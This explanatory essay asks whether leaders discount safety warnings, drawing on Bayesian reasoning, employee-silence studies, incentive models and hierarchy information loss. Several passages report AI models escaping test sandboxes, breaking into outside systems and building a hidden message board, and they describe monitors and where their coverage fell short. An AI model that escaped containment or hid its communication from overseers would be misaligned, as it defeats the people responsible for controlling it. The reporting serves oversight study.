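# Do leaders discount safety warnings from their own engineers?

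## What does it mean to discount a warning?

Leaders of organisations that handle dangerous technology rely on safety controls when they decide whether to launch, ship or carry on. A safety control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a seal, a test, a monitor or a restriction on who may use a system. Few leaders ever see a control at work, so they learn its condition from technical staff. A warning from those staff that a control is missing, weak or failing may be the only sign leaders get before something goes wrong.

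After an accident, people often learn that somebody knew of the danger, and they complain that the leaders did not listen. The leaders may never have received the warning, may have received it and not believed it, or may have believed it and gone ahead anyway. An organisation that wants to do better has to find out which of these happened, because a new reporting channel won't help if the leaders had already read the report, and stronger evidence won't help if they were already convinced.

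### Controls that leaders do not see

A spring holds a chemical reactor's pressure-relief valve shut until the pressure inside passes a set limit. The valve then opens and vents the reactor before it bursts. The valve rarely has to open, and from the outside a sound valve looks exactly like a seized one. The fitter who tests it on a bench finds out whether it works, but the plant manager sees only a tick in a maintenance log. If the fitter had to free the valve with a hammer before it would pass, the fitter knows something relevant to the manager's decisions that the manager does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry.

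An AI company's counterpart to the valve is a monitor on a model under test. To measure how well a new model can break into computers, developers give it hacking exercises inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor the company built after some of its Claude models got into real computer systems during such exercises. When the monitor flags an attempt to probe or escape the sandbox, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Before that summer, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests in real time but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. "We monitor our evaluations" would have been true under either arrangement, so an executive who reads only that sentence doesn't know which one is in force, although the engineers on the team do.

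Weeks can pass between a team seeing a warning sign and leaders learning of it. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around 26 May an internal team had already seen an agent (a model that acts through software tools) posting on an improvised message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The agents had built the board inside a service that supplied them with software packages. In early July, after responders had found that agents had taken over that same service, the board and its significance were still "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but they mainly covered internal coding work,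 and these agents were running research workloads.

### Five points at which a warning can fail

A fault in a safety control can fail to prompt a decision to stop for five reasons. Nobody may notice the fault. Someone may notice it but send no warning. The people who pass the warning on may soften it. The leader may receive it intact but give it too little weight, or may believe it and overrule it.

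A warning can fail in three ways, and each leaves different evidence. Filtering means that the warning is never sent, or is lost or softened before it reaches the person who decides. Discounting means that the decision-maker receives the warning but gives it less weight than its evidence deserves. Overruling means that the decision-maker accepts that the warning may be true but goes ahead for other reasons.

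| What went wrong | The leader's state of mind | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the fault | Did not know | No message, log entry or test result from before the discovery mentions it |
| Nobody sent a warning | Did not know | Private notes, chats or anonymous survey answers describe the fault; nothing addressed to management does |
| People softened the warning | Knew a milder version | Successive drafts of the same report, with the alarming figures or words dropping out on the way up |
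| The leader discounted it | Knew and disbelieved | The full warning in the leader's hands, and a record of how likely the leader thought the fault before and after |
| The leader overruled it | Believed and chose otherwise | A signed acceptance of the risk, or minutes that concede the danger and give a reason for proceeding |

Documents from the time are better evidence here than memories, because once harm has happened, leaders are more comfortable saying they never knew about a warning than admitting they knew and went ahead.

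A fault can go unnoticed for a long time if it also disables the record-keeping. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models as very low, which it has since revised to low. When the company later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It is still hard to prove that nobody noticed the fault. An engineer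 created the setting, and if that engineer or anyone else understood what it did on the contractor platforms and kept quiet, then the fault was noticed but the warning was never sent.

People can detect softening only by comparing a message with the record behind it. Anthropic tried a version of this in August 2026, on a report meant for the public rather than its own management. According to The Next Web, the company gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and had it check whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The resulting review rated the draft largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticism fair, said that with more time it would have been worth addressing in more detail, and published anyway. This was overruling on a very small scale, because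 the company went ahead without disputing the objection.

Staff can discount a warning that their leaders never hear about, so the right label can also depend on whose role is being considered. On 27 June, by OpenAI's account, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. If they gave the alert too little weight, they discounted it. For a more senior executive who heard nothing more about it, the same event would be filtering.

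Research does not always distinguish between these failures. Studies of software projects use the term "deaf effect", which Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, defines as managers' failure to "hear, respond to or accept" reports of problems and change a failing course. A doctoral thesis, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, likewise includes managers who do not hear the bad news, those who ignore it and those who overrule it. The term would therefore cover both a manager who never received the report and one who read it, agreed with it and carried on anyway.

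In experiments, too, it is hard to tell whether someone disbelieved a warning or believed it and went ahead anyway. Cuellar asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who has just received a report of serious problems with a new system, and to decide whether to put the system into use or hold it for further testing. The experiment varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. Students were more willing to change course if they saw the report as relevant, which depended on the reporter's credibility and role and on how risky they thought the project was. But in the scenario, management was also pressing the project leader to go live. A student who went live may have disbelieved the report, or may have believed it and given in to management, and the decision alone doesn't show which. To find out, an experimenter would also have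 to ask students how likely they thought it was that the report was right, and would then need to know what that probability should have been.

### How much weight is enough

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It combines the probability, before the warning, that a control is broken (the prior) with how often engineers would warn if the control were broken and how often they would warn if it were sound.

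Suppose a leader starts with a 5% chance that a control is broken. The engineer responsible for it warns in 80% of cases when it is broken and in 20% of cases when it is sound, since instruments glitch and careful people err on the side of speaking up. Now picture 1,000 such controls. Fifty are broken, and they produce 40 warnings. The other 950 are sound, and they produce 190. Of the 230 warnings, 40 concern a control that is really broken:

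(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%

A leader who does this calculation correctly will still think, after the warning, that the control probably works. Saying so is not in itself discounting the warning. But a 17% chance that the control is broken may be ample reason to stop, depending on the consequences of stopping and of a failure.

A second warning raises the chance of a fault from 17% to about 46%. Each warning from an engineer of this kind multiplies the odds of a fault by four (80 divided by 20), so the odds go from 1 to 19 before any warning to 4 to 19 after one and 16 to 19 after two. A third warning would raise the chance to 77%. This holds only if the warnings are independent, meaning that once the true state of the control is fixed, one engineer's warning makes another's no more likely. Warnings from two engineers who read the same faulty gauge are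 not independent. If the second engineer would have repeated the first's warning whether or not there was a fault, the leader should stay at 17%.

Discounting can now have a number. A leader who hears one warning and moves from 5% to 8% has discounted it: the odds have not even doubled, where the evidence called for quadrupling them. So has a leader who goes correctly to 17%, receives a second independent warning, and stays there on the ground that the matter has already come up. (Laboratory studies of advice mostly use a simpler yardstick, the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards an adviser's estimate as a fraction of the distance between them.)

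Bayes' rule requires inputs that people must estimate, and a real dispute may well be about those estimates. A leader who began at 1% would correctly calculate a risk of only about 4% after the same warning. If 5% was the right starting point, that leader is badly wrong, but the mistake is overconfidence in the control before any warning was given. Another leader may think the engineer raises too many false alarms. If the engineer warned in 60% of cases when nothing was wrong, a warning would justify moving only from 5% to about 7%. If the true false-alarm rate is 20%, the leader who moves to 7% has discounted the warning by misjudging the engineer. A log of the engineer's past warnings, and of how each turned out, would settle which rate is right.

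Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the tasks on which a model practises. Automated monitors flagged environments that looked flawed, and people decided whether each flag was right. In some cases the reviewers dismissed valid flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers discounted the flags only if they thought the monitors were less reliable than they really were. Reviewers who know that many flags are false will dismiss some valid ones even if they weigh every flag correctly. Anthropic's response addresses both possibilities, since it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make the monitors more precise.

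Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested how well people do this in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They started 500 people at even odds between two possibilities and showed them signals of 16 different strengths. People changed their estimates too little when a signal was right at least two-thirds of the time and too much when it was right less than three-fifths of the time, with the changeover at about 64%. The engineer in the example is right 80% of the time, which is well within the range where people underreact.

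The shortfall can be estimated from the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted, in which perceived strength is 0.88 times the true strength raised to the power 0.76. If strength is the logarithm of the ratio between the two warning rates, an interpretation that reproduces the 64% changeover, then a warning that should multiply the odds by four multiplies them by about three. Someone who started at 5% would move to 14% instead of 17%. This is an extrapolation, since the participants started at 50% and faced an abstract puzzle with small rewards. But they still fell short despite holding no rank over anyone, so a study that finds leaders below the Bayesian answer doesn't show that power makes people less responsive to warnings unless it also measures people without power. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals they receive, so a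 leader may make too little of a second warning.

Silence is also evidence. Hearing nothing from the same engineer should lower the leader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 5% to about 1.3%, because a broken control would have drawn a warning four times in five. Suppose that half of all warnings are lost at random on the way up. A warning that arrives is still equally strong evidence, because the loss halves both rates, to 40% and 10%, and the ratio stays at four to one. Silence is much weaker evidence, and the chance of a fault after hearing nothing rises to about 3.4%. A leader who does not know about the losses will still estimate 1.3%, less than half the correct figure, without having discounted any warning.

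## Why do staff withhold or soften bad news?

An engineer who reports a fault in a control can expect some unpleasantness and cannot be sure that anyone will fix it. Employees give reasons like these when researchers ask why they kept quiet, and economists have shown how ordinary pay arrangements can give them more reason to do so. But some of the reluctance has nothing to do with employment, because people hesitate to pass on bad news even to strangers who have no power over them.

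### The mum effect

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this hesitation the mum effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Participants in their experiment learned that another participant needed to call home for either good or bad news, and then had the chance to tell that person. They passed on good news more readily than bad.

According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude the many other reasons people have to keep quiet outside a laboratory. The recipient had not treated the messenger well or badly beforehand, and the two did not work together or expect to. The messenger had no part in causing the news and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

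The effect also appears when messenger and recipient never meet. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for the addressee, either important or trivial. More of the good-news cards came back, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. Awkwardness in front of the recipient can't explain this, because a finder only had to put the card in a letterbox.

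Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to share bad news. Messengers may be protecting their own image or sparing the recipient's feelings, and Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, compared these motives among close friends and strangers. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a later experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. People were more reluctant to share bad news than good news in every channel, whereas concern for their image should have made them less reluctant when nobody could see them. The researchers concluded, contrary to earlier work, that a private fear of distressing the recipient fitted the results better. Protection from punishment would do little to stop an engineer from softening a report to avoid distressing a colleague, such as the one who built the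 faulty control.

These experiments compare bad news with good, so part of the gap might come from people's eagerness to share good news, a possibility that *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) raised. Interviews with employees avoid this problem because they describe specific concerns that they decided to keep to themselves.

### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time management students at one university, all of whom had full-time jobs in consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

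Fifteen people had kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which was the most common subject. Fourteen had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked, or about ideas for improving it. One man at a non-profit said that when there were holes in the research process, staff generally said nothing to the project directors. Eight had withheld concerns about ethics or fairness. A faulty safety control could fall under any of these headings, because people designed it and maintain it, and the organisation may already have told the public that it works.

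Each person gave several reasons. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and eleven feared damaging a relationship. Ten thought that speaking up would make no difference, nine feared retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. The numbers are too close and the sample too small for the order to mean much, but fear of formal punishment was clearly only one reason among several. Milliken and colleagues explain that people worry about labels because coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and include that person in fewer discussions, which makes the job harder even if no manager takes action.

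The sample was young and fairly inexperienced, and 13 of the 40 interviewees gave their own inexperience or low rank as a reason for silence. Older staff might speak more freely, or less freely if they have more to lose. The interviewees were also recalling past events and may have wanted to look good. Milliken and colleagues think that wish would lead them to understate their silence, because management students like to see themselves as people who speak up.

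Earlier research that Milliken and colleagues review suggests that subordinates tended to leave out more bad news when they hoped for promotion and when they distrusted their boss, although the evidence was inconsistent. An ambitious engineer is often the one with the most responsibility for a control, so people who rely on that engineer's reports may not learn of problems with it.

### Fear, futility and unspoken rules

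Fear and futility can both keep an employee quiet, but they work differently. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a rough calculation of expected costs and benefits. In symbols, an employee speaks up if

p × b > c

where p is the chance that speaking will get the problem fixed, b is how much the employee values the fix, and c is the expected cost of speaking. Fear raises c, and a sense of futility lowers p. Suppose an employee values the fix at 100, gives it a 5% chance and expects a cost of 20. The expected benefit is only 5, so the employee says nothing. A promise of no retaliation might cut the cost to 10, since the labels and soured relationships would remain, and silence would still win. If the employee had seen managers act on a third of past reports, the expected benefit would be about 33, and the employee would speak even at the original cost.

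Milliken and colleagues add that fear can distort these estimates, because frightened people more easily recall cases that ended badly. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. In these studies, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness was a key factor in employees' silence. An employee who feels powerless may expect both that speaking up will change nothing and that it will do them serious harm, so the finding doesn't show which expectation keeps people silent.

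Employees also learn from one another what to expect if they speak up. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew of the same issue and were also uneasy about raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, such as a man who proposed ideas at a meeting and got unkind emails in reply. Others had only seen someone else get a bad response.

In 2000, Morrison and Milliken proposed a theory of why staff stay silent, which they called organisational silence. Staff talk to each other, watch what happens to those who speak up, and come to share a belief that doing so is dangerous or pointless. The belief can spread from one subject to many. Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be worse where decisions are centralised and where managers differ demographically from the staff below them. In *Sounds of Silence*, a popular account of the idea, they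 imagine a chief executive who walks about without clothes. Employees whisper about it behind closed doors, and the executive takes the lack of comment as approval. The theory was plausible, but *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, which applied it to bad news about computer projects, noted that nobody had yet tested it empirically.

Sometimes people do no calculation at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies of beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or out of place. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where such beliefs held people back even from suggestions meant to help the company, and then used a survey to check whether the beliefs were common elsewhere. From the pages' *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five they identified:

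- The boss identifies with the present way of doing things, and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Only the last of these rules is plainly about punishment. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that people may feel "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear. An employee who follows the rules may never have seen anyone punished for breaking them, and may sincerely say in a staff survey that nobody at the company is afraid.

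The rule about solid data makes warnings more reliable, but it also means leaders should be less reassured when they hear none. Take the engineer from the earlier example, who warned in 80% of cases when a control was broken and in 20% when it was sound. Suppose the rule cuts those rates to 30% and 1%. A leader who starts at a 5% chance of a fault should now move to about 61% after a warning, instead of 17%. But the leader will hear nothing about 70% of the broken controls, and after silence the chance of a fault is 3.6% instead of 1.3%.

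### Biased reports on software projects

Software projects are useful for studying how staff soften bad news, because managers have to report on them at regular intervals whether the news is good or bad. Natovich, Derzy and Natovich (2013), in *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management*, cite a study by Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) that found bias, generally optimistic, in more than 60% of the status reports examined. Bias here includes making an estimated finishing date look slightly better, so the figure doesn't mean that most project managers hide disasters. But a senior executive who takes such reports at face value will usually think that projects are in better shape than they are.

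Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed 561 project managers about how they reported to their executives. Projects with better reporting performed better, and optimistic bias made the reporting worse. Good performance could also partly explain the better reporting, since a manager whose project is going well has little to hide. *Biased project status reports*, a survey of 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, found that people were more likely to bias their reports on large, important and weakly controlled projects. A missed warning is also likely to do the most harm on those projects.

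Experiments can give better evidence of causes, although participants respond to an invented project and risk nothing. In 2001 Smith, Keil and Depledge varied how much harm would follow if nobody reported a project's problems, and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. People who felt more responsible for reporting were less reluctant to do it. But when other researchers repeated the experiment almost exactly, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command. So it would be unwise to rely on a sense of duty to get bad news to a boss. In *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'*, Keil, Smith and colleagues tested how an organisation's climate and differences in what subordinates and bosses know affect willingness to report. They note that senior managers can take months or even years to learn fully what has gone wrong on a large project.

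MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* draws on 14 studies of the subject over 15 years. According to Carrier Management's (2014) summary, organisations often put a senior executive in charge of a troubled or important project to give it weight, but subordinates tended to report less accurately the more power they thought the leader had.

Some rosy reports are unintentional, because the manager is optimistic about a young project. Charles Iacovou, who co-wrote the review, advises executives to be wary of optimists and risk takers. The evidence on personality is thin, though, and some of it favors optimists. Natovich and colleagues gave 42 people four cases of bad news on a project and found some support for the idea that people with more optimism, hope, resilience and confidence are more willing to tell a client. Hopeful managers may see fewer problems but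 find it easier to admit the ones they do see.

The failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the American health-insurance website, in October 2013 shows that softened reports are only part of the problem. Some members of Congress said they had been told as late as September that the $630 million project was on track, and accused contractors and the administration of withholding information. But according to MIT Sloan Management Review, an outside consulting firm had given a clear warning in late March, and some high-ranking White House officials had heard about its contents in April. Congress may have received filtered reports, but if those officials failed, they did so by discounting or overruling the warning.

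### When pay depends on the boss's opinion

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers who had no fear of awkwardness and cared only about pay would still shade their reports if their firm judged them by a supervisor's opinion. The economist Robin Hanson explains the reasoning in *Why Yes Men* on Overcoming Bias.

A boss needs to know some quantity X, such as the percentage chance that a control will fail under load. An engineer can investigate and produce an estimate S, which gets closer to X the harder the engineer works. The boss has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn the true X, the boss can only reward a report for being close to B. This still encourages the engineer to work hard, as long as the engineer knows nothing about B, because both S and B are estimates of X and a more careful S will on average be closer to B.

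Now suppose the engineer has picked up a hint, H, about what the boss thinks. The report that earns most is no longer S. In a simple version it is a weighted average:

R = (1 − w) × S + w × H

The better the engineer's hint about what the boss believes, the more weight, w, the report gives to that belief. Suppose the engineer's tests point to a 30% chance of failure, the boss seems to believe 5%, and w is 0.6. The report that pays the engineer most is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15%, half the engineer's own estimate. If the engineer knows exactly what the boss thinks, w is 1 and the report is 5%, which contains no information from the tests. The engineer then has no financial reason to run them.

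The assumption that nobody learns X fits safety controls that rarely have to work, such as the relief valve. When events soon reveal X, a firm can pay staff for accuracy, which reduces the problem.

Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. They may also centralise more decisions than they would if workers had no wish to conform. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports, but an annual appraisal based on a manager's impression is far from such a contract. Nyman and Cummins found that competing for rewards based on rank can also push employees to agree too much with preconceived notions. Paying each employee on an individual contract reduced the problem.

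Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model should hide their own view until the report is in, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain. Hanson suggests that such bosses want to show dominance, or that their own bosses will judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. If so, a manager may gain from hearing agreement even when it is worthless as evidence, and telling the manager about the distortion won't remove it.

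### When a warning stops the project

Often the truth does come out, unless the firm stops the project first. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, examine what a firm must pay to hear bad news early in that case. Their model has five steps:

1. The firm announces how it will pay the engineer.
2. The engineer chooses high or low effort, which the firm cannot see.
3. The engineer privately learns x, the probability that the project will succeed. High effort makes a high x more likely.
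4. The engineer reports x, and the firm decides whether to cancel.
5. If the project goes on, it succeeds or fails, and the firm pays accordingly.

Suppose first that the firm will not interfere with the project, whatever the engineer reports. It can pay a bonus if the project succeeds and only the basic wage if it fails, regardless of the report. The engineer then loses nothing by being honest, so the firm doesn't have to pay extra for a warning. It can still use the warning to prepare, for example by licensing another company's technology in case its own fails.

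A cancelled project can't earn the success bonus, so an engineer who gets nothing for a warning will keep quiet and hope the project succeeds. The firm therefore has to pay an engineer whose warning leads it to cancel less than the reward for success but more than the wage for a failure that came without warning. If the success bonus is W, the project's chance of success is x, and the firm wants to cancel whenever x is below some cutoff z, this payment has to be z × W. Staying silent earns the engineer x × W on average, so the engineer will speak up exactly when x is below z.

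A firm that pays engineers for warnings also pays those whose projects are in trouble because they did not work hard. If the firm cancels a project, nobody can tell how it would have turned out, so the firm loses its best evidence of the engineer's effort. To keep engineers working hard, it has to raise the bonus for success, and the payment for warnings rises with it.

Some invented numbers, put through Levitt and Snyder's formulas, show how much this can matter. Success brings the firm 51 and failure costs it 51, so it breaks even on average when x, the chance of success, is one half. For the engineer, high effort is equivalent to losing 1 in pay. After low effort, every value of x between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After high effort, the chance that x falls below any given level is the square of that level, which raises the average x from 1/2 to 2/3. All payments to the engineer are on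 top of the basic wage.

| The firm's policy | Engineer's effort | Success bonus | Payment for a warning that leads to cancellation | Average extra pay | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | High | 6 | None | 4 | 13 |
| Cancel when x is below 1/2 | High | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 12.75 |
| Cancel when x is below 1/3 | High | 8.1 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| Flat wage, cancel when x is below 1/2 | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.75 |

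If the firm never cancels a project, high effort raises the chance of success by one sixth, and a bonus of 6 is just enough to make that effort worthwhile for the engineer. If the firm cancels every project it expects to lose money on, the bonus has to double. Cancelling bad projects saves the firm 4.25 on average, but the firm pays the engineer 4.5 more, so it would do better not to ask for warnings at all.

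The firm's best policy is to cancel only projects whose chance of success is below about one third. Levitt and Snyder prove more generally that a firm that wants high effort should let some projects run even though it expects them to lose money. This policy is hard to keep to. Once an engineer admits that a project has a 40% chance of success, the firm will want to cancel it, and engineers who foresee this will behave as if the cutoff were one half. A firm that can't commit to the lower cutoff may therefore choose never to seek early warnings, and its leaders will then learn of failures only when they happen.

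The model counts only the firm's own gains and losses, so it leaves out injuries to outsiders who receive no compensation. When a failed safety control would cause such injuries, the policy that maximises the firm's profit will let too many dangerous projects continue. Levitt and Snyder also assume that the engineer cares only about pay and effort. They remark that nobody worries about whether a pilot will report a faulty aircraft, because the pilot is on board, and that an airline could send its mechanics along on the flight if it doubted them.

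Levitt and Snyder say independent auditors are valuable because they have no past effort to defend. The same is true of an engineer who had no hand in building a control. But an auditor who has missed something has the same motive to hide it, and auditors still depend on what the staff tell them. Carrier Management describes a study of state government managers who reported to a board that oversaw computer projects. Some staff tried to thwart the auditors' questions. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and increased their scrutiny, and the staff then became more defensive and misreported more.

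## What happens to a warning as it passes up the hierarchy?

An engineer with a warning usually tells a manager, who tells a more senior manager, who may tell the chief executive. Each manager has to understand the warning, judge whether it matters and put it into new words. The warning can weaken at every step, even if everyone is honest and wants it to get through. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for this effect of organisational structure.

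### Losses that nobody intends

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that the loss of information between levels of a hierarchy limits how large a firm can profitably grow. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which people passed stories and drawings along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. After 18 people had redrawn an owl in turn, it was recognisably a cat. People in these chains were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

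Williamson's model uses a fraction, α, for how much of a superior's intentions a subordinate effectively carries out. It covers reports going up as well as orders going down, because a manager with poor information gives poor orders. A firm with n levels has n − 1 handovers, so if each preserves the same fraction, the share that survives the whole chain is

A = α^(n − 1)

If each handover preserves 90% of what is passed on, 73% remains after the three handovers in a firm with four levels. If each manager supervises ten people, adding a level multiplies the number of front-line workers by ten but their useful work by only nine. Useful work per worker falls with each added level while wages do not, so eventually another level costs more than it brings in.

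Removing levels helps only up to a point. A firm with 625 front-line workers needs five levels if each manager supervises five people, and three if each supervises 25. If 90% of a warning survives each handover, 66% reaches the top of the five-level firm and 81% reaches the top of the three-level firm. But managers in the three-level firm have only a fifth as much time for each subordinate. If that lowers the share surviving each handover to 81%, only 66% reaches the top there too.

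Williamson assumed that information lost at one level is never recovered higher up. In a real firm, an engineer can attach the original test results, and a senior manager can phone the engineer. But both take time, and senior people have little to spare.

### Summaries and traffic lights

Drawing on the economist Anthony Downs, Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* (1999) states that the more people an official has to hear from, the shorter each message must be, and that a message condensed by many officials in turn ends up very different from the original. Suppose 1,000 engineers each write a one-page report. Each of 100 managers condenses ten reports into one page, and each of ten senior managers condenses ten of those pages into one. The chief executive reads ten pages, and 99% of the text has been lost even though no one hid anything.

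Summaries can also turn several doubts into one reassuring line. Suppose a system depends on five safety controls, and the engineer in charge of each reports a 10% chance that it will fail. The company marks a control green if that chance is below 15%, so the manager correctly writes "all safety controls green". But if the controls fail independently, the chance that at least one will fail is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chief executive can't work this out from the summary, because a green mark could mean 1% or 14%.

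Traffic-light ratings also let managers make the news sound slightly better at each level. A software practitioner writing in Dr. Dobb's gives one anecdote about a team that had been reporting serious political problems on its project, the equivalent of a red rating. The project manager changed this to yellow by writing that the team found the project challenging. The next manager up changed it to green by writing that the team enjoyed the challenges. After these two small changes of wording, the chief information officer received the opposite of the team's message.

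### Managers who shade reports, and superiors who correct for it

In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) expected officials to make such changes routinely. In his theory of large organisations, officials act at least partly out of self-interest, and different types have different things to hide. "Climbers" want power, income and prestige, so they have reason to conceal faults that reflect badly on them. "Conservers" want security and convenience, and may play down anything that would force a change. "Zealots" are devoted to a particular policy and may leave out evidence against it.

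In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), an earlier summary of the theory, Downs predicted that these distortions often accumulate instead of cancelling out. In an organisation with many levels, the people at the top may get a picture too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Some evidence about climbers comes from the survey of about 250 members of state government project teams described in MIT Sloan Management Review, in which people with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport.

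But superiors know this happens. Most of them remember shading their own reports to a boss, so they mentally adjust what they read. Downs called this counter-biasing. If an engineer estimates a 30% chance of failure and three managers in turn each cut the figure by a fifth, the leader reads about 15%. A leader who knows their habits can divide by 0.8 three times and get back to about 30%.

The correction works only if the leader is right about the managers' habits. If the three managers had passed on the 30% unchanged, the same leader would raise it to 59%. Managers who expect a correction also have a reason to shade more, since the correction would make an honest report overstate the risk. No correction can recover details that a summary left out. A leader who suspects that green often means yellow still doesn't know which of the green controls to worry about.

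Distrust can also make the reports worse. When the state auditors increased their scrutiny of project teams, for example, the teams' reports became more defensive. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) add in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* that the teams in this cycle thought the scrutiny was unfair and did nothing for their projects.

Downs's other remedy was to give leaders more than one source of information. He thought duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels were necessary, despite seeming wasteful, because they let leaders check how distorted the official reports are.

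### What silence is worth after three layers

Silence is less reassuring when warnings get lost, as the earlier example of the engineer and the leader showed. In a second example, the leader again starts at a 5% chance of a fault, but three managers stand between the engineer and the leader. If each manager passes on 80% of the warnings they receive, about 51% of the engineer's warnings reach the leader (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

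The engineer warns about 80% of broken controls and 20% of sound ones, so the leader hears about only 41% of the broken ones and 10% of the sound ones. After silence, the chance that the control is broken is

(0.05 × 0.59) / (0.05 × 0.59 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 3.3%

A leader who assumes that managers pass on every warning will estimate a 1.3% chance that a control is broken if no warning about it has arrived. In a company with 1,000 such controls, 50 of them broken, that leader expects to hear nothing about roughly ten of the broken ones, but the real number is about 30. This happens even though each manager in the chain passes on most of the warnings they hear.

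The calculation assumes that managers drop warnings at random, so a true warning is as likely to be lost as a false alarm. It also assumes that managers never soften the warnings they pass on, that nobody sends a warning twice, and that the leader has no other source of information. The first assumption matters most, because checking warnings is part of a manager's job. The table shows what happens if managers are better or worse than random at choosing which warnings to pass on.

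| What each of three managers passes on | Chance of a fault if a warning arrives | Chance of a fault if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 17% | 1.3% |
| 80% of all warnings | 17% | 3.3% |
| 90% of true warnings, 50% of false alarms | 55% | 2.2% |
| 60% of true warnings, 80% of false alarms | 8% | 4.6% |

When managers can tell true warnings from false ones, the warnings that reach the leader are far more useful, but silence is somewhat less reassuring. A leader with hundreds of controls to watch might well accept that trade. In the last row, managers hold back true warnings more often than false ones, perhaps because a real fault is more embarrassing or would delay a launch. The leader then learns almost nothing from silence, and a warning that does get through deserves little weight. If the leader discounts it, the cause is the managers' filtering rather than a failure to weigh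 evidence.

### Do top managers know only 4% of the problems?

The 80% in this example is invented, but many management articles give figures under the name "the iceberg of ignorance". Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* quotes the usual wording from a graphic on LinkedIn, which says that top management knows 4% of an organisation's front-line problems, middle management 9%, supervisors 74% and employees 100%. The quotation attributes the numbers to a 1989 study by a consultant, Sidney Yoshida.

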